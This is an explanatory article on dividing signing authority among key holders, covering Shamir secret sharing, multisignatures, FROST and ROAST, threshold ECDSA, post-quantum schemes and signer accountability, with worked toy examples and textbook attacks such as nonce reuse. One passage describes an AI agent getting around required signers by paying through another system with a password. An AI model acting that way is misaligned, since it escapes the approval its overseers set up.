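# Dividing authorization among several key holders: threshold cryptography, multisignatures and key ceremonies

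## How a secret or a signature is divided among several people

Threshold cryptography divides control of a secret key among several parties, so that some minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. It is one of a family of techniques, some much simpler, for making an action impossible unless several independent parties agree to it. A company that requires three signatures on a large cheque has the same aim, but relies on a bank clerk to check them. The cryptographic versions replace the clerk with a calculation that fails when a signature is missing.

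A newer question is whether these techniques could also govern what AI systems do. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can move money, publish software and change settings on other machines. If one of those actions requires a cryptographic key, whoever controls the key can block it. Splitting the key among, for example, a developer, an outside auditor and a public body would give each of them a part in the decision. This arrangement amounts to shared authority only if many conditions besides the mathematics are also met.

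Under the usual rule, called *m-of-n*, any m of the n key holders can act together, but fewer than m cannot. Each holder is a person, organisation or machine that controls one key or one piece of a key. The number m is the threshold, and any group of at least m holders is a quorum. A 2-of-3 rule still works if one holder disappears, and still protects the key if one betrays the others.

### What a signature does

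Most of the actions at issue consist of making a digital signature. This is a string of bits that a computer calculates from a message and a private key, which is a very large secret number. The key's owner can give everyone the matching public key, which lets anyone check that the signature fits the message without learning anything useful about the private key. According to the US federal standard for signatures, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), a recipient can use a signature to detect changes to the message, confirm who signed it, and show a third party evidence that the claimed signer signed it.

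Many systems also treat a valid signature as an order. A payment network moves money, or a phone installs an update, only if the signature is valid. Anyone who has the signing key, which is a number, can therefore authorize the action. A thief can copy the key without altering the original, and the computer checking the signature cannot distinguish one the owner intended from one an intruder made with the same key.

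The danger can also come from insiders. In *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bank employee who signs off high-value transactions and goes rogue. The bank can lose the money even if its software and hardware are flawless.

### Splitting a secret: Shamir's scheme

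The oldest cryptographic approach is to split the key itself into pieces. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from the problem of storing a key. Keeping one copy in a safe place protects its secrecy, but a single breakdown, death or act of sabotage can destroy it. Storing copies in several places reduces that risk but gives the key more chances to leak.

Physical locks and keys can solve the problem, but the number required is impractical. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Each group of five needs its own lock, which none of its members can open but every other scientist can, and there are 462 ways to choose five people out of eleven. Each scientist belongs to 210 of those groups, so he needs keys to the other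 252 locks.

Shamir's own method rests on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, and one point does not. Take the number 5 as the secret and suppose that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone has to do the splitting, and the literature calls this person the dealer. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder receives the height at another point, which is that holder's share:

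- holder 1 gets f(1) = 8
- holder 2 gets f(2) = 11
- holder 3 gets f(3) = 14

All the arithmetic is done modulo 17, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17, much as a clock keeps only the remainder after division by 12. These three shares are all below 17, so this has not changed them yet.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. They need the height at zero of the line through their two points, which is always a weighted sum of their shares. The weights depend only on which holders take part. For points 1 and 3, ordinary algebra gives 3/2 for the first share and −1/2 for the other. Arithmetic modulo 17 has no fractions, but multiplying by 9 replaces halving, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves remainder 1. The weight 3/2 becomes 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves 10, and −1/2 becomes −9, which is the same as 8. The two holders compute 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, and subtracting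 11 × 17 = 187 leaves the secret, 5. Holders 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and −1 and get 16 − 11 = 5. Holders 2 and 3 would use 3 and −2 and get 33 − 28 = 5.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through height 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7; and if it were 16, the slope would be 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the seventeen possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share, even with unlimited computing power. Most cryptography offers a weaker guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited time could in principle break it.

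The modulus helps keep a single share from revealing anything about the secret. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, the holder of a share of 8 at x = 1 would know that the secret is smaller than 8. The dealer must also allow a slope of zero, even though each share then equals the secret, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out 8.

For higher thresholds the line gives way to a curve with more bends. A threshold of m needs a random polynomial of degree m − 1, because m points fix such a curve and m − 1 points leave it free to pass through any height at zero. Brandão and colleagues work a 3-of-5 example modulo 11 with the secret 6 and the parabola 6 + 9x + 8x². Its five shares come to 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. The third friend is thus holding the secret itself, and has no way to find out. (NIST's notation can confuse here. Its "f-out-of-n" counts the compromised parties that a scheme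 can tolerate, so this example has f = 2.)

Shamir pointed out that the dealer can issue a fresh set of shares for the same secret by drawing a new line through the same starting height. With 5 + 11x, the shares in the small example become 16, 10 and 4. An intruder who stole holder 1's old share and then holder 2's new one would combine 8 and 10 and get 6 instead of 5. Shamir also showed how to give holders unequal power. In his example, a company sets a threshold of three and gives the president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can then sign a cheque alone, because the scheme requires three shares but not three people.

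The basic scheme also relies on everyone submitting the correct share. If holder 3 submits 15 instead of 14, the sum becomes 200 and the reconstructed secret is 13 instead of 5. Holder 3 knows that adding 1 to a share of weight 8 shifted the result by 8, so if the others announce 13, she alone can work out that the real secret is 5. More elaborate versions, called verifiable secret sharing, let the participants check one another's contributions.

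George Blakley independently published a different threshold scheme in June 1979, five months before Shamir's paper appeared. Blakley's scheme hides the secret in the point where several planes meet, and each holder knows one plane. Shamir described it in his paper as "somewhat less efficient", and Shamir's polynomials became the standard tool.

### Three ways to divide power over a key

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but the simplest way to sign with that key is for a quorum to combine its shares and rebuild it. In Shamir's cheque machine, each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The machine reads any three cards, reconstructs the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. One dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge a cheque. However, the machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who has tampered with it can copy the key and sign without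 the executives. Once a quorum has rebuilt the key, its control over later signatures depends on the key having actually been destroyed.

A *multisignature* avoids this by never having a common key. Each holder signs the message separately with their own private key, and the verifier, the person or program that checks the signatures, counts the valid ones against the threshold. Bitcoin has long allowed this. Bitcoin Optech's *Threshold signature*, a reference page for developers, explains that an ordinary multisignature payment has to include the required signatures and the public keys of all the holders, so a 2-of-3 payment carries two signatures and three public keys. The arrangement is easy to understand, needs no elaborate protocol, and lets the holders use quite different devices. Its drawback is that the rule is not contained in the signatures. Hallam-Baker (2021), in *Threshold Signatures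 in Elliptic Curves*, an internet draft that has since expired, notes that the application or some other infrastructure must state which signatures suffice. A program that can only check one signature therefore cannot take part, and anyone who can edit the list of accepted keys can change the quorum.

In the remaining method, a *threshold signature*, the holders jointly compute one signature while the key stays in pieces. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines the general idea as a distributed computation in which several parties reproduce the result of a cryptographic algorithm without combining the secret key in one place. As the small example shows, rebuilding Shamir's secret takes only a weighted sum of the shares. In some signature schemes, the private key enters the signature through one multiplication and one addition, so each holder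 can apply the right weight to his own share, compute a partial signature from it and send only that. The partial signatures add up to the signature that the whole key would have produced. Making this safe against cheating participants takes considerable care, and protocols such as FROST are designed to do so.

A threshold signature verifies under one public key, with the same software as any other signature, so it can be used with older systems that don't support quorums. According to Bitcoin Optech, someone observing a payment signed this way cannot tell which parties signed, or even that several had to.

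In *distributed key generation*, the holders create the shares of a new key together without a dealer, so nobody holds the whole key at the start either. Companies that look after cryptocurrency for others usually sell the combination of distributed key generation and threshold signing as *multiparty computation* (MPC), though strictly that term refers to the broader practice of computing a result from inputs that each machine keeps to itself.

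Threshold signing is less settled than the other two methods. NIST's project page, *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, dates from 2018, and the project is still gathering reference material. By autumn 2026 NIST listed 60 previewed proposals from three rounds, some of them for supporting tools rather than threshold schemes, and had not set deadlines for full submissions. Companies already use threshold signing without a standard.

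### Devices and ceremonies

None of the three methods determines where a key or share is physically stored. It is often kept in a *hardware security module*, or HSM, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. An intruder who takes over a computer connected to an HSM may be able to request signatures, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The HSM will still sign whatever an authorised request contains. Some HSMs impose an m-of-n rule and stay locked until enough operators have presented their smart cards. The buyer then has to trust the manufacturer. Hallam-Baker describes the HSM as a black box that its users cannot audit, and suggests giving it only one share, with the other in the application or in another HSM. A dishonest device could then spoil a signature but not make one by itself.

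A *key ceremony* is a scripted, witnessed and recorded event at which participants create or use an important key. Creating the key is the delicate step because someone could keep a copy undetected. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows the secret, and nobody can tell from the shares whether the dealer kept it. Similarly, a laptop that generated a key may not have erased it. The organisers therefore write down every step in advance, have witnesses compare what happens with the script, and keep logs or video that outsiders can examine later. The best-known example is the set of ceremonies for the root zone, the top level of the internet's domain name system. The ceremony produces evidence that the key was handled properly, but the value of that evidence depends on whether the witnesses understood what they were watching and whether the machines did what their screens displayed.

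### When a quorum means shared authority

A correct m-of-n scheme guarantees only that nobody can produce the signature or recover the secret without at least m keys or shares. Five conditions must hold for this to mean that the people and institutions involved share authority.

Requiring several keys or shares helps only if the holders are really separate. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls this principle "separation of privilege" and gives bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. Levchenko (2017) reprints the passage in *Principles*, a set of slides for a security course. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a lock with two keys is better than a lock with one because different programs, organisations or individuals can take charge of the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough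 to compromise the protected information. Two keys in one drawer, or three shares held by one company president, meet the required number without providing this protection.

Separation can fail less visibly when holders who have never met run the same software. Suppose each of three holders has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in. The chance of break-ins at two or more, which would defeat a 2-of-3 scheme, is about 0.03%. Now add a 0.5% chance that a flaw in a program they all use exposes all three. The total rises to about 0.53%, nearly eighteen times as much, and adding more holders who run the same program would not bring it below 0.5%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Brandão and colleagues write for NIST that an "f-out-of-n" property does not by itself imply better security than a conventional scheme, and that the extra components and channels may even give an attacker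 more targets. They say that diversity of operators, locations, vendors and operating systems also matters. Three copies of one AI model, asked to approve each other's actions, would have little such diversity.

An m-of-n rule does not ensure that the key holders know what they are approving. A key holder need not be an approver, meaning a person asked to judge the action before it goes ahead. A server can hold a key and sign everything it receives, and a person can sign a string of digits he cannot interpret, which is called blind signing. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An m-of-n rule may be a prescript or a formality, and the signatures look the same in both cases.

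Cryptographers acknowledge that their proofs do not guarantee that the group signs only what it should. Hallam-Baker counts an attack that induces a signer to contribute to an unauthorised signature as a breach of the scheme, but places attacks on the access control channel outside the scope of the algorithm. Brandão and Peralta suggest that designers assume a malicious go-between who can pass messages between the clients and the signing group and authorise the requests. Under that assumption, a scheme can meet the cryptographic definition of security, with the key safe and every signature well formed, while the group signs whatever the go-between chooses.

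*The action cannot happen without them.* Requiring signatures prevents an action only if some machine refuses to act without them. In another passage that Levchenko reprints, Saltzer and Schroeder ask for "complete mediation", meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Those are the places to look for a way around the signers. An administrator who can replace the checking program, lower the threshold or restore an old backup does not need the quorum, and neither does anyone who kept a copy of a rebuilt key. Similarly, an AI agent that needs three signatures to pay through one system can bypass the signers if it can reach the same bank account through another system with a password. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind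 it may have changed in the meantime.

*Others can tell who signed.* People behave differently when an approval will bear their name, and after a disaster somebody has to be able to ask the right person why. Separate signatures identify each signer. A threshold signature proves that some quorum acted under the group's key but doesn't identify its members. Chen and colleagues say a recipient can show a signature to a third party as evidence, but a threshold signature is evidence only against the group. Bitcoin Optech acknowledges the difficulty for anyone who wants outside auditing and mentions, as one remedy, sending all communication among the signers through a logging server. That works as long as the server's operator keeps an honest log, which adds one more party to trust. Rebuilding the key has the same problem, since the finished signature doesn't show whose shares were used.

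Even an honest sole key holder can cause delays by being unavailable. Security Magazine quotes Apostol Vassilev of NIST, a co-author of the 2019 bulletin, on individuals who "get sick or go on vacation" and hold everything up. Setting the threshold below n solves this problem, and Shamir chose his numbers with it in mind. If n = 2m − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, the scheme survives the loss of m − 1 shares and also the exposure of m − 1 others. But any n − m + 1 holders can block an action by staying away: two in a 2-of-3 scheme, three in a 5-of-7 scheme, and one if everyone must take part. Shamir saw merit in giving a large enough minority a veto, but warned that giving every member one can paralyse the group. In some threshold protocols, one bad participant may be able to prevent signing altogether, although the protocol will never sign wrongly. Brandão and Peralta note that a definition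 of security may deliberately let an attacker abort the computation in this way, so that secrecy and correctness are easier to achieve.

The conditions conflict with each other. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder but lockout more likely, and for a key that controls funds on a blockchain, lockout can be permanent because no one can issue a replacement. The need for speed also makes informed approval harder. People in three time zones can reasonably take a day over one important decision, but they cannot do that for an AI agent that makes several hundred requests an hour. Standing approval for a whole class of actions would reduce the number of requests, but holders would again be approving actions without examining them.

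## FROST: one signature made jointly by several signers

FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold) is a threshold signature protocol that works with Shamir shares. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published it in 2020. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), which engineers usually cite as RFC 9591, specifies it for programmers. The 2-of-3 example with the secret 5 and the shares 8, 11 and 14 is large enough to show each step.

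### An ordinary Schnorr signature

Schnorr signatures depend on an operation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve, but powers of 8 modulo 103 follow the same rules on a small scale. These powers take 17 different values and then repeat, so arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 17, as it is for the shares. The public key for the secret 5 is 8⁵ mod 103 = 14. Anyone could recover the 5 here by trying all 17 exponents, but the curves in the FROST specification have at least 2²⁵² possible exponents, and no known method on today's computers can find the right one.

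To sign alone, the key's owner picks a random number to use once, called a nonce, and publishes a commitment to it. If the nonce is 15, the commitment is 8¹⁵, or 66, which fixes the nonce without revealing it. The owner then feeds the commitment, the public key and the message into a hash function, which outputs an unpredictable number called the challenge. Suppose the challenge is 4. The response is the nonce plus the challenge times the secret, so 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17.

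The signature consists of the commitment 66 and the response 1. A verifier recomputes the challenge and checks that 8¹ equals 66 × 14⁴ modulo 103. Both sides equal 8.

### Creating the key without a dealer

Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of scope, and their appendix describes only a version with a dealer. Komlo and Goldberg's original protocol includes distributed key generation, in which each holder acts as dealer for a secret of their own and the group's secret is the sum of these secrets.

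In the example, holder 1 draws the line 2 + 6x, holder 2 draws 9 + x and holder 3 draws 11 + 13x. Each holder works out the height of their line at 1, 2 and 3, modulo 17, and privately sends each result to the holder with that number. Holder 1 then has 8, 10 and 7, which add up to 25, or 8 modulo 17. Holder 2 adds 14, 11 and 3 and gets 11, and holder 3 adds 3, 12 and 16 and gets 14. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 22 + 20x, which is 5 + 3x modulo 17, but this time nobody has seen the 5.

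A dishonest holder could send the others numbers that do not lie on one line. Each holder therefore publishes commitments to the two numbers that define their line. Holder 1's commitments are 8² = 64 and 8⁶ = 9. Holder 3, who received 3 from holder 1, checks that 8³ equals 64 × 9³ modulo 103, and both come to 100. Multiplying the three commitments to the starting heights (64, 76 and 23) gives the public key, 14. Each holder must also prove that they know their own starting height. Without that proof, the last holder to publish could pick a commitment that cancels the others' and make the public key one of their own choosing.

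### Two rounds of signing

Signers 1 and 3 now want to sign a message. A coordinator, which can be any computer, picks the signers, passes messages between them and assembles the signature. The arithmetic below leaves out the real protocol's binding factor.

In round one, each signer picks a fresh nonce and sends the coordinator a commitment to it. Signer 1 picks 6 and sends 8⁶ = 9, and signer 3 picks 9 and sends 8⁹ = 76. Neither needs to know the message yet.

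In round two, the coordinator sends both signers the message and the list of commitments. Each multiplies the commitments together, which gives 66, and hashes that with the public key and the message. Suppose the challenge is again 4. Each signer then adds their nonce to the product of the challenge, their Shamir weight and their share. As before, the weights are 10 for signer 1 and 8 for signer 3:

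- signer 1 computes 6 + 4 × 10 × 8 = 326, which is 3 modulo 17
- signer 3 computes 9 + 4 × 8 × 14 = 457, which is 15 modulo 17

The coordinator adds 3 and 15 and gets 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The finished signature is 66 and 1, the same signature a single holder of the secret would have produced with the nonce 15. This works because the two nonces add up to 15, the two weighted shares add up to 5, and a Schnorr response depends on the nonces and shares only through those sums. The verifier makes the same check as before, against the same public key.

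The coordinator learns no secrets, and the messages can cross a public network as long as the signers and the coordinator can tell who sent each one. Connolly and colleagues also describe a variant without a coordinator, in which each signer sends its messages to all the others.

FROST leaves the application to decide whether a message should be signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend checks on incoming messages so that participants "do not operate as signing oracles for arbitrary messages". FROST works on the complete message, so signers can inspect it. However, an application may hash a long message first, and a signer who receives only the hash cannot see what they are signing.

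### Why each signer needs two nonces

The simplified version above is unsafe if signers take part in many sessions at once. Suppose attackers control signer 3 and the coordinator, and signer 1 has two sessions open, with nonces 6 and 2. Signer 1's weighted share is 10 × 8, or 12 modulo 17. If the challenges are 4 and 7, signer 1 answers 6 + 4 × 12 = 54, or 3, in the first session and 2 + 7 × 12 = 86, or 1, in the second. The sum of these answers, 4, is also the answer signer 1 would give with the nonce 8 and the challenge 11, because 8 + 11 × 12 = 140, which is 4 modulo 17.

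Signer 1 never agreed to sign anything with the challenge 11, but the attackers can compute the commitment for the nonce 8 in advance by multiplying the two commitments that signer 1 published. They then look for a message of their own whose challenge, under that commitment and their own contribution, equals the sum of the challenges in the two open sessions. They can influence those challenges because they choose signer 3's commitments after seeing signer 1's. Once they find such a message, they add signer 3's part and have a valid signature on a message that signer 1 never saw. With keys of realistic size, two sessions are far too few for the search to succeed, but a few hundred simultaneous sessions make it easy.

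FROST prevents this by having each signer commit to two nonces. The signer then uses the first nonce plus the second multiplied by a binding factor, which is a hash of the group's public key, the message, all the signers' commitments and the signer's own number. If the attackers change signer 3's commitment to steer a challenge, they also change signer 1's binding factor and therefore the nonce signer 1 uses, so they no longer have a fixed total to aim for.

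### What the security proof guarantees

FROST is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack. This means that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to m − 1 signers cannot produce a valid signature on a new message, even if the attacker can get the group to sign any other messages.

Security definitions differ on which messages count as "new" when deciding whether an attacker has forged a signature. Suppose a 3-of-5 group has one corrupt member, and one honest member approves a payment while the other three refuse. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026), a preprint on a faster variant called FROST2, sets out a series of increasingly strong definitions. The weakest covers only messages for which no honest signer has given a partial signature, so it does not rule out a forged signature on this payment. The next one rules it out, because it lets the attacker collect honest partial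 signatures as long as these and the corrupt signers together fall short of the threshold. A third applies that limit separately to each signing request, so that an attacker cannot combine partial signatures from several attempts at the same message. The weakest definition is inadequate for a group that uses FROST to make decisions, because a scheme that meets only that definition could let one approval count as more than one vote.

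The proof also depends on assumptions about what happens outside the protocol:

- *Honest key generation.* If a dealer kept a copy of the key, or somebody tampered with the generation, the threshold is meaningless.
- *Fresh nonces.* Suppose signer 1 answers the challenge 4 with 3 and then, reusing the nonce 6, answers the challenge 7 with 5. The answers differ by 2 and the challenges by 3, so three times the weighted share is 2 modulo 17. That makes the weighted share 12 and the share 8. With the binding factor an attacker needs a third answer, but the result is the same.
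- *Correct code.* The proof covers the specification, and a program can depart from it. For example, it might skip the checks on incoming commitments, or take a little longer for some secret values than for others and so leak them to anyone with a stopwatch.
- *Separate machines.* The proof assumes that attackers control fewer than m signers, and a common-cause failure can break that assumption.

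The nonce rule conflicts with a common safety measure. Ordinary Ed25519 signing, a widely used form of Schnorr signature, derives the nonce from the key and the message, so a faulty random number generator can do no harm. A group signer who did this would reuse a nonce whenever asked to sign the same message again, while the other signers could change their nonces and therefore the challenge. Connolly and colleagues instead have signers hash 32 new random bytes together with their share. They put the chance of a repeated nonce at no more than 2⁻¹²⁸ if a signer makes at most 2⁶⁴ signatures.

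The proof that Connolly and colleagues cite also assumes that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which in the example means finding the 5 from the 14. A large enough quantum computer could solve this problem.

### When a signer stalls or cheats

Any selected signer can stop a FROST signature by sending a wrong response or none at all. A wrong response is easy to trace. If signer 3 sends 16 instead of 15, the sum becomes 2, and the final check fails because 8² is 64 and the check requires 8. The coordinator can test each response against a public value for that signer's share, which it has held since key generation. Signer 1's response passes, but signer 3's gives 13 instead of 66. Connolly and colleagues suggest removing such a signer from later sessions, though they leave the mechanism to the application.

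Silence is harder to deal with, because a signer who refuses looks just like one whose network is down. FROST cannot identify a silent signer, and trying other combinations of signers can take a long time. A 5-of-7 group has 21 possible quorums, and if two members secretly stall, only one of the 21 will work.

ROAST, which Tim Ruffing and colleagues published in 2022, is a wrapper around FROST that solves this without a time limit. The coordinator starts a session as soon as m signers are available. A signer who returns a valid response also sends commitments for a future session and becomes available again, while a signer who has not answered stays out of new sessions. Each stalled session therefore ties up at least one faulty signer permanently. The 5-of-7 group needs at most three sessions, since its two faulty members can stall only two. ROAST keeps several sessions open at once, so it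 relies on the binding factor for protection.

Neither protocol helps if too few members are willing to sign, and both depend on the coordinator to make progress. A malicious coordinator cannot forge a signature, but it can exclude chosen signers or never finish. This gives it some power over the outcome when a quorum is used to share authority. Running several coordinators, or none, reduces that power.

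### Why threshold ECDSA is harder

Many systems accept only ECDSA, an older signature standard that most cryptocurrency accounts use. In ECDSA, the response is (h + r × secret) ÷ nonce, where h is the hash of the message and r is a public number derived from the nonce's commitment. The nonce is also secret, and dividing by it multiplies the secret by the nonce's inverse.

Signers can add numbers that are split between them without talking to each other, but they cannot multiply them that way. Suppose two secrets are both 7, with the first split into 3 and 4 and the second into 2 and 5. The first signer holds 3 and 2, and the second holds 4 and 5. If each signer multiplies their own two pieces, the results are 6 and 20, which add up to 26 instead of 49. The missing 23 is 3 × 5 plus 4 × 2, and each of those products combines numbers held by different signers, who must not show them to each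 other.

Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder's protocols of 2018 and 2020, known as GG18 and GG20, handle these cross terms with a kind of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The first signer encrypts its 3 and sends it to the second, who multiplies it by 5 and adds a random mask without decrypting it, then sends back the result. The first signer decrypts the masked product, and the two then hold pieces that add up to 15. Every pair of signers has to do this.

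The encryption also works modulo a much larger number than the signature does, so a cheating signer can send values outside the expected range and learn something about another signer's share from the outcome. To prevent this, the signers must attach proofs that their numbers are in range and that their encryption keys are well formed. Leaving out one check can expose the whole key. Thieves exploited THORChain's GG20 system in 2026.

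Several responses to NIST's call for threshold schemes use other tools for the multiplication. The DKLs proposal uses oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of two messages without the sender learning which, and others use a different family of encryption. The choice of tool changes which proofs the signers need, but every version still has to multiply secrets that no one may see. FROST avoids this multiplication, so it is the simpler choice wherever the verifier accepts Schnorr signatures.

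### Standards and quantum computers

Connolly and colleagues published RFC 9591 through a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, and state that it is not a standard. NIST's own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since August 2022, according to its list of publications. In its current call, which covers both Schnorr and ECDSA, NIST asks each team for a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a statement on patents. Brandão and Peralta expect a first report on the submissions around 2027. Their original deadline for complete packages was 19 October 2026, but NIST has yet to confirm that date.

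NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, and Brandão and Peralta write that threshold versions of them will eventually be disallowed too, except when combined with a quantum-resistant scheme. An organisation that adopts FROST today should therefore expect to replace it.

The replacements are harder to share. ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature that NIST standardised in 2024, resembles Schnorr in that its response is also a nonce plus a challenge times a secret. But its security depends on the numbers staying small, and the signer must start again if a response is too large, because releasing it would leak information about the key. Shamir's weights are not small; in the example, −1/2 became 8, about as far from zero as a number modulo 17 can get in either direction. The signers must also decide together whether to start again, without showing one another a rejected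 response. Three teams in NIST's preview rounds, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, and two of them have declared possible patent claims.

Brandão and Peralta allow a compromise in which a group produces a quantum-resistant signature through a signing protocol that is not itself quantum-resistant. This is reasonable if no attacker has a quantum computer during signing.

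Hash-based signatures, which NIST has also standardised, are even harder to produce jointly. The signer mostly computes long chains of hashes, so there is no algebraic structure that would let partial signatures be added together. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, cites a result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that rules out any threshold protocol that treats the hash function as a black box. The signers would have to compute the hash function jointly, which Porechna considers impractical. The alternative she cites needs a trusted setup and a large amount of stored data.

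### Threshold approval without a threshold signature

Porechna's own proposal, a July 2026 preprint from the company EternaX Labs, drops threshold signatures. Each approver signs with an ordinary key, using any scheme, and also contributes to a separate "seal" built from Shamir shares. An operation goes through only if the checking program accepts both the signatures and the seal.

The seal uses two secret numbers that the holders generate jointly and use for one operation only. The program hashes the operation to a number x, and the seal is the first secret times x plus the second. If the secrets are 5 and 2, with shares 8, 11, 14 and 8, 14, 3 respectively, and x is 4, the seal is 5 × 4 + 2 = 22, or 5 modulo 17. Holder 1 computes 8 × 4 + 8 = 40, or 6, and holder 3 computes 14 × 4 + 3 = 59, or 8. Combining these with the usual weights gives 10 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 124, which is 5. The holders also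 reveal their two shares, and the program compares these with hashes recorded at setup, so it can check the seal without holding any secret.

To move to quantum-resistant signatures, each approver then only has to replace a key. Holders can keep their signing keys in standard HSMs, and the verifier can see who approved. Supplying the one-time secrets is manageable, since Porechna estimates that each of 20 members would send about 12 megabytes to prepare 10,000 operations.

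The closest comparison is an ordinary multisignature with quantum-resistant keys, which Porechna calls the simplest baseline and which already provides a threshold and a record of who signed. Her scheme adds protection against thieves who steal m signing keys but not the shares. This is useful if holders store their keys and shares separately, since an intruder who has taken over a holder's computer may otherwise be able to use both. Even with separate storage, if the m holders whose keys were stolen have already revealed their shares for an operation that never went through, the thieves can reuse those shares to authorise a different one.

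Existing software also does not recognise the output as a signature. A blockchain account that accepts only a standard signature can use the scheme only if an HSM holds the account's master key and checks the seal before signing, which puts a single device back in control. Porechna's security analysis assumes that the attacker chooses which holders to corrupt before setup, whereas real intruders usually target whichever holder turns out to be weakest. She acknowledges that bribing or coercing m holders defeats her scheme, as it does multisignatures and threshold signatures.

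## Telling who signed: multisignatures, threshold signatures and accountable schemes

Signers 1 and 3 made the signature in the FROST example, which consists of the numbers 66 and 1. Signers 1 and 2 could have made exactly the same one. Their shares are 8 and 11, and their Shamir weights are 2 and 16, since −1 is 16 modulo 17. If they pick the nonces 3 and 12, their commitments are 100 and 81, which multiply to 66 modulo 103. The challenge is therefore 4 again, and the responses are:

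- signer 1 computes 3 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 67, which is 16 modulo 17
- signer 2 computes 12 + 4 × 16 × 11 = 716, which is 2 modulo 17

These add up to 18, which is 1 modulo 17. As before, the verifier checks that 8¹ equals 66 × 14⁴ modulo 103, and nothing in that equation identifies a signer.

In practice two quorums would almost never produce the same signature, because nonces are random. But any given signature fits all three pairs equally well, because each pair has 17 ways to pick nonces that produce it. Even unlimited computing power and knowledge of the shares would not reveal which pair signed. *Threshold signatures and accountability* (2019), a talk by the Bitcoin developer Andrew Poelstra, gives the reason: the weighted shares always add up to the same secret, whoever supplies them.

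The coordinator learns who took part because it collects the responses one at a time, but its records are poor evidence of who signed. If holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they can work out the line 5 + 3x and, from it, holder 3's share, 14. They can then compute a response that passes the coordinator's check for signer 3, even if signer 3 took no part. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* that any quorum can generate everyone's shares in Shamir's scheme and in the usual verifiable versions of it.

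A multisignature shows which keys signed, because each signature matches one of the listed keys. This holds for Bitcoin scripts and for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. No owner can compute another's private key, so two owners cannot sign in the name of a third.

### Reasons to hide the signers and reasons to name them

Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022) gives one example that calls for privacy and one that calls for accountability. A company that splits its web server's key among several machines wants to hide which machines are online, as well as the threshold, which would tell an attacker how many machines to break into. A bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer needs to know which three approved it if the transfer turns out to be fraudulent.

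When the signers are people, a thief can also use a public record of who signed to choose whom to bribe, threaten or trick, and the record exposes anyone who voted for an unpopular action. A threshold signature protects signers less in a small group. If a 5-of-7 group signs, at most two members did not take part, so any three members include at least one who signed.

The main argument for naming signers is deterrence. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001) argue in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* that company officers would sell off assets more often if they had "a mathematical guarantee of anonymity". They offer no data, but the incentive is plain enough. Naming signers also helps detect key theft. Poelstra gives the example of a 2-of-3 group that keeps one key offline for emergencies. If a signature made with that key turns up unexpectedly, the group knows that someone has obtained the key.

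The aims of hiding signers from outsiders and identifying them after a bad approval conflict less than they seem to, because those outsiders are rarely the people who would investigate.

### Naming the signers in one short signature

Adding the signers' names to the message before the group signs it does not prove who signed, as Micali and colleagues explain. In a 3-of-6 group, members a, b and c can sign a message that lists d, e and f. If the threshold is more than half the group, any two quorums overlap, so at least one listed member must have signed, but nobody can tell which.

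In their own scheme, the accountable-subgroup multisignature, each member has a separate key and there are no shares. Suppose three members have the secrets 2, 6 and 10, and so the public keys 64, 9 and 93. Members 1 and 3 multiply their nonce commitments together, much as in FROST, and hash the result with the message and the list of signers to get the challenge. If the nonces add up to 15, the combined commitment is 66, and if the challenge is 7, the responses add up to 15 + 7 × (2 + 10) = 99, or 14 modulo 17. The verifier reads the list, multiplies the public keys of members 1 and 3 to get 81, and checks that 8¹⁴ equals 66 × 81⁷, which it does, since both are 34. If someone changed the list to members 1 and 2, the combined key would be 61 and the right-hand side would be 100, even if the challenge stayed the same.

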